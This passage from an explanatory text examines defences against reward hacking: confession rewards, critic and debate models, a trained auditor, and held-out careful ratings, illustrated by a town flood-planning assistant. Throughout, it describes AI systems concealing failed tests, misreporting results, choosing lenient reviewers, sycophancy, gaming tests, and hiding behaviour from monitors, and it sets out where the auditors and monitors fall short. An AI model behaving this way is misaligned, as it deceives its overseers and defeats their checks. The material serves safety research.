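A report that admits a failed test usually gets a lower score than one that leaves it out. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method for avoiding this, called "confessions". After its main answer, the system writes a separate account of what it did wrong. The reward for this account is independent of the score for the task, so an admission can't lower the task score.

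The separation makes admitting a failure the better choice even if the checker rarely catches false denials. Suppose an account earns 1 point unless the checker notices that it is false, and the checker notices a false denial with probability c. Admitting the failure earns 1 point and denying it earns 1 − c on average, so admitting it scores higher whenever c is above zero. If the admission also takes 0.4 points off the report's score, which is the amount the assistant lost by disclosing a failure when the panel was 70% trusting, admitting the failure earns only 0.6 in total. It then scores higher only if the checker catches more than 40% of false denials.

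Some checking is still necessary. If the checker knows no more than the panel, c may be zero for the failures that matter most, and the system can learn to deny them. In the town, the checker would need the simulator's log. The reward also has to depend on the accuracy of the account, not the number of faults admitted, or the assistant will confess to things it didn't do. The assistant can confess only to faults it can recognise, so if its plan overlooked the care home by mistake, its account wouldn't mention the problem.

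The main report may be as misleading as before, so someone has to read the second account and act on it. The developer will be tempted to lower the task score whenever the system admits a fault, but that would again give the system a reason to hide faults.

### Giving the evaluator an assistant

Before the panel votes, a second model can read the report and the log and write a critique of possible faults. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and the panel decides which is right. The hope behind both methods is that people can check a specific objection even when they couldn't have found it themselves. Rahtz and colleagues list debate among the techniques that will need to improve in case future systems tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise.

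The value of a critic depends on how well it separates good reports from bad ones. Take the earlier example, in which 60% of plans pass the severe flood test and a success, a disclosed failure and a concealed failure are worth 1, 0 and −1. Suppose the assistant never mentions the result, and the panel knows this and how reliable its critic is:

| Critic | Flags concealed failures | Flags successes | Apparent worth of a concealed failure |
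| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.20 |
| Weak | 50% | 40% | 0.19 |
| Strong | 80% | 20% | −0.22 |

With the strong critic, a flagged report has a 73% chance of hiding a failure and an apparent value of −0.45, while an unflagged report has an apparent value of 0.71. The critic flags four in five concealed failures, so on average they look worse than disclosed ones, and concealment no longer has an advantage. The weak critic produces many objections but has almost no effect.

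Some evidence suggests that models can tell good work from work that only scores well. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) took 500 good answers and 500 that exploited a reward model. The reward model scored the two groups almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. This tested GPT-4's own judgement, so it doesn't show that people would judge better with its help.

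Other findings count against relying on critics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found flawed criticism in at least a quarter of the cases where a model had picked the answer people preferred. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a reward based on a model's judgement inherits that model's blind spots and biases. Explanations from the system itself carry a similar risk. Farquhar and colleagues allow a system to explain a step before the overseer approves it, but note that this can make single-step tricks more likely.

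Debate might have helped the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues, because a second debater would have had a reason to point out that the invented quotations weren't in the passage. But the hurried evaluators would still have had to check the passage, and an opponent trained to win could have invented quotations as well.

### Training an auditor

Beigi and colleagues also trained a small network, the auditor, to detect answers that exploit the reward model. In the first of the method's two stages, a language model called the hacker learns to write answers that score highly on a fixed reward model without being caught by the auditor. The auditor learns to tell the hacker's answers from answers that people preferred, using the reward model's internal activations, which contain information that the final score leaves out. A high-scoring answer may simply be good, so for training the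 team mainly selected hacker answers that scored above the preferred answer and also differed from the rejected one in an unusual way.

In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the auditor's confidence A that the answer is genuine:

reward = score × A^γ

The auditor gave genuine answers an average confidence of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%. The method requires a scale on which zero is the worst score, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. Comparisons alone don't determine the zero point, so the developer has to choose it carefully.

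The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy is the share of test questions on which the model gave in to a user who disagreed with a correct answer, and gaming is the share of programs that exploited the visible tests:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Programs that passed held-out tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
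| Standard | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The fourth row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same hacker without the auditor. Much of the improvement comes from the hacker's examples, and the auditor adds to it. GPT-4 was used to classify which programs counted as gaming, so the gaming column depends on another model's judgement.

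An auditor mostly detects the kind of exploitation it was trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy or excessive length were nearly as good at detecting the other problem, but they scored only 0.58 and 0.55 on gaming in code, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method also requires access to the internals of a reward model that stays fixed during training.

For the town, the auditor's most important limit is that it learns what "genuine" means from people's preferences. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that come from faults in those preferences. It could catch an assistant that adds a fifth map to raise its score from the reward model, but it would probably pass a report that omits the flooded bridge, because the panel itself prefers such reports.

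Penalising what a monitor detects can teach a system to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. But Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that better-designed interventions reduced reward hacking in some cases.

### Ratings that never enter training

The simplest safeguard is to have careful evaluators rate a sample of trials and to keep their ratings out of training, so that training puts no direct pressure on the system to exploit them. These evaluators can spend a day on a trial, read the whole log and rerun the scenarios. If the ordinary ratings rise while the careful ones fall, the developer knows that the ordinary ratings no longer track careful judgement.

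Farquhar's team and Liang's team both relied on such a check. The programming model that wrote trivial tests would have looked better than the other model without the held-out tests, and if there had been no second rating, the shopping assistant that misled its customers would have looked slightly better than the honest one.

Careful ratings take a long time, and evaluators need many of them to find rare problems. If 2% of trials contain a certain fault, evaluators have to check about 150 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At four hours each, that is 600 hours of work. The town could check fewer trials by focusing on those where mistakes are most dangerous, such as conversations with people who say they are afraid to leave home.

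The ratings also lose some of their independence if the developer uses them to choose between systems. Suppose careful ratings of individual reports have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the town checks 100 reports from each version of its assistant. Each version's average rating then has a standard error of 0.2 points. If the town compares 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest average, that average will overstate that version's quality by about 0.37 points. Rating a fresh sample of reports from the chosen version corrects this.

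This safeguard only detects a problem, so someone still has to find the cause and change the training, as Cursor did when its monitoring revealed needless questions. It also needs evaluators who know more than the panel, because a second group that reads the same two pages would overlook the same bridge.

### The flood panel, redesigned

Suppose the town starts again. Before training, its panel spends a day reviewing invented reports that the reward model scores very high or very low. During training, an engineer approves each planning step before anyone knows how the plan turns out. The assistant writes its two pages and then a separate account of what went wrong, which a checker compares with the simulator's log. A critic that can read the same log writes its objections. Residents rate advice only after seeing a simulated flood, and every month two outside specialists examine 50 trials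 whose ratings never enter training.

| Earlier failure | What would catch it | What this depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward model overrates maps | Invented reports, or an auditor | The panel has to see that extra maps add nothing |
| The report leaves out the two scenarios in which the bridge floods | The critic or the separate account | Both need an accurate log |
| The report claims that a failed test succeeded | The checker who compares the account with the log | The assistant can't edit the log |
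| The assistant gives up on the eastern road too early | Step approval | The engineer has to understand the route |
| The assistant sends its drafts to the treasurer because he is easier to satisfy | Step approval | The engineer has to see the choice of reviewer as a step |
| Anxious residents get false reassurance | Hindsight, or the outside specialists | Someone has to compare the advice with the flood risk |
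| The panel gradually comes to accept plans with a single route | Possibly the outside specialists | They must not have changed their own standards too |

The assistant would gain nothing from an easy review by the treasurer, because the later rating wouldn't count towards the choice of reviewer. But step approval won't prevent that choice if the engineer thinks the treasurer is a sensible reviewer anyway. Hindsight can also make bad advice look good. If a simulated flood leaves a resident's street dry, reassurance will seem like good advice, so she would have to see many floods, sampled in proportion to their likelihood.

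The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. A panel that no longer cares about second routes would approve of single-route plans both in invented reports and after simulated floods. It would also dismiss a critic's objection that the plan has only one way out. Only the outside specialists might notice that the panel's judgement had changed.
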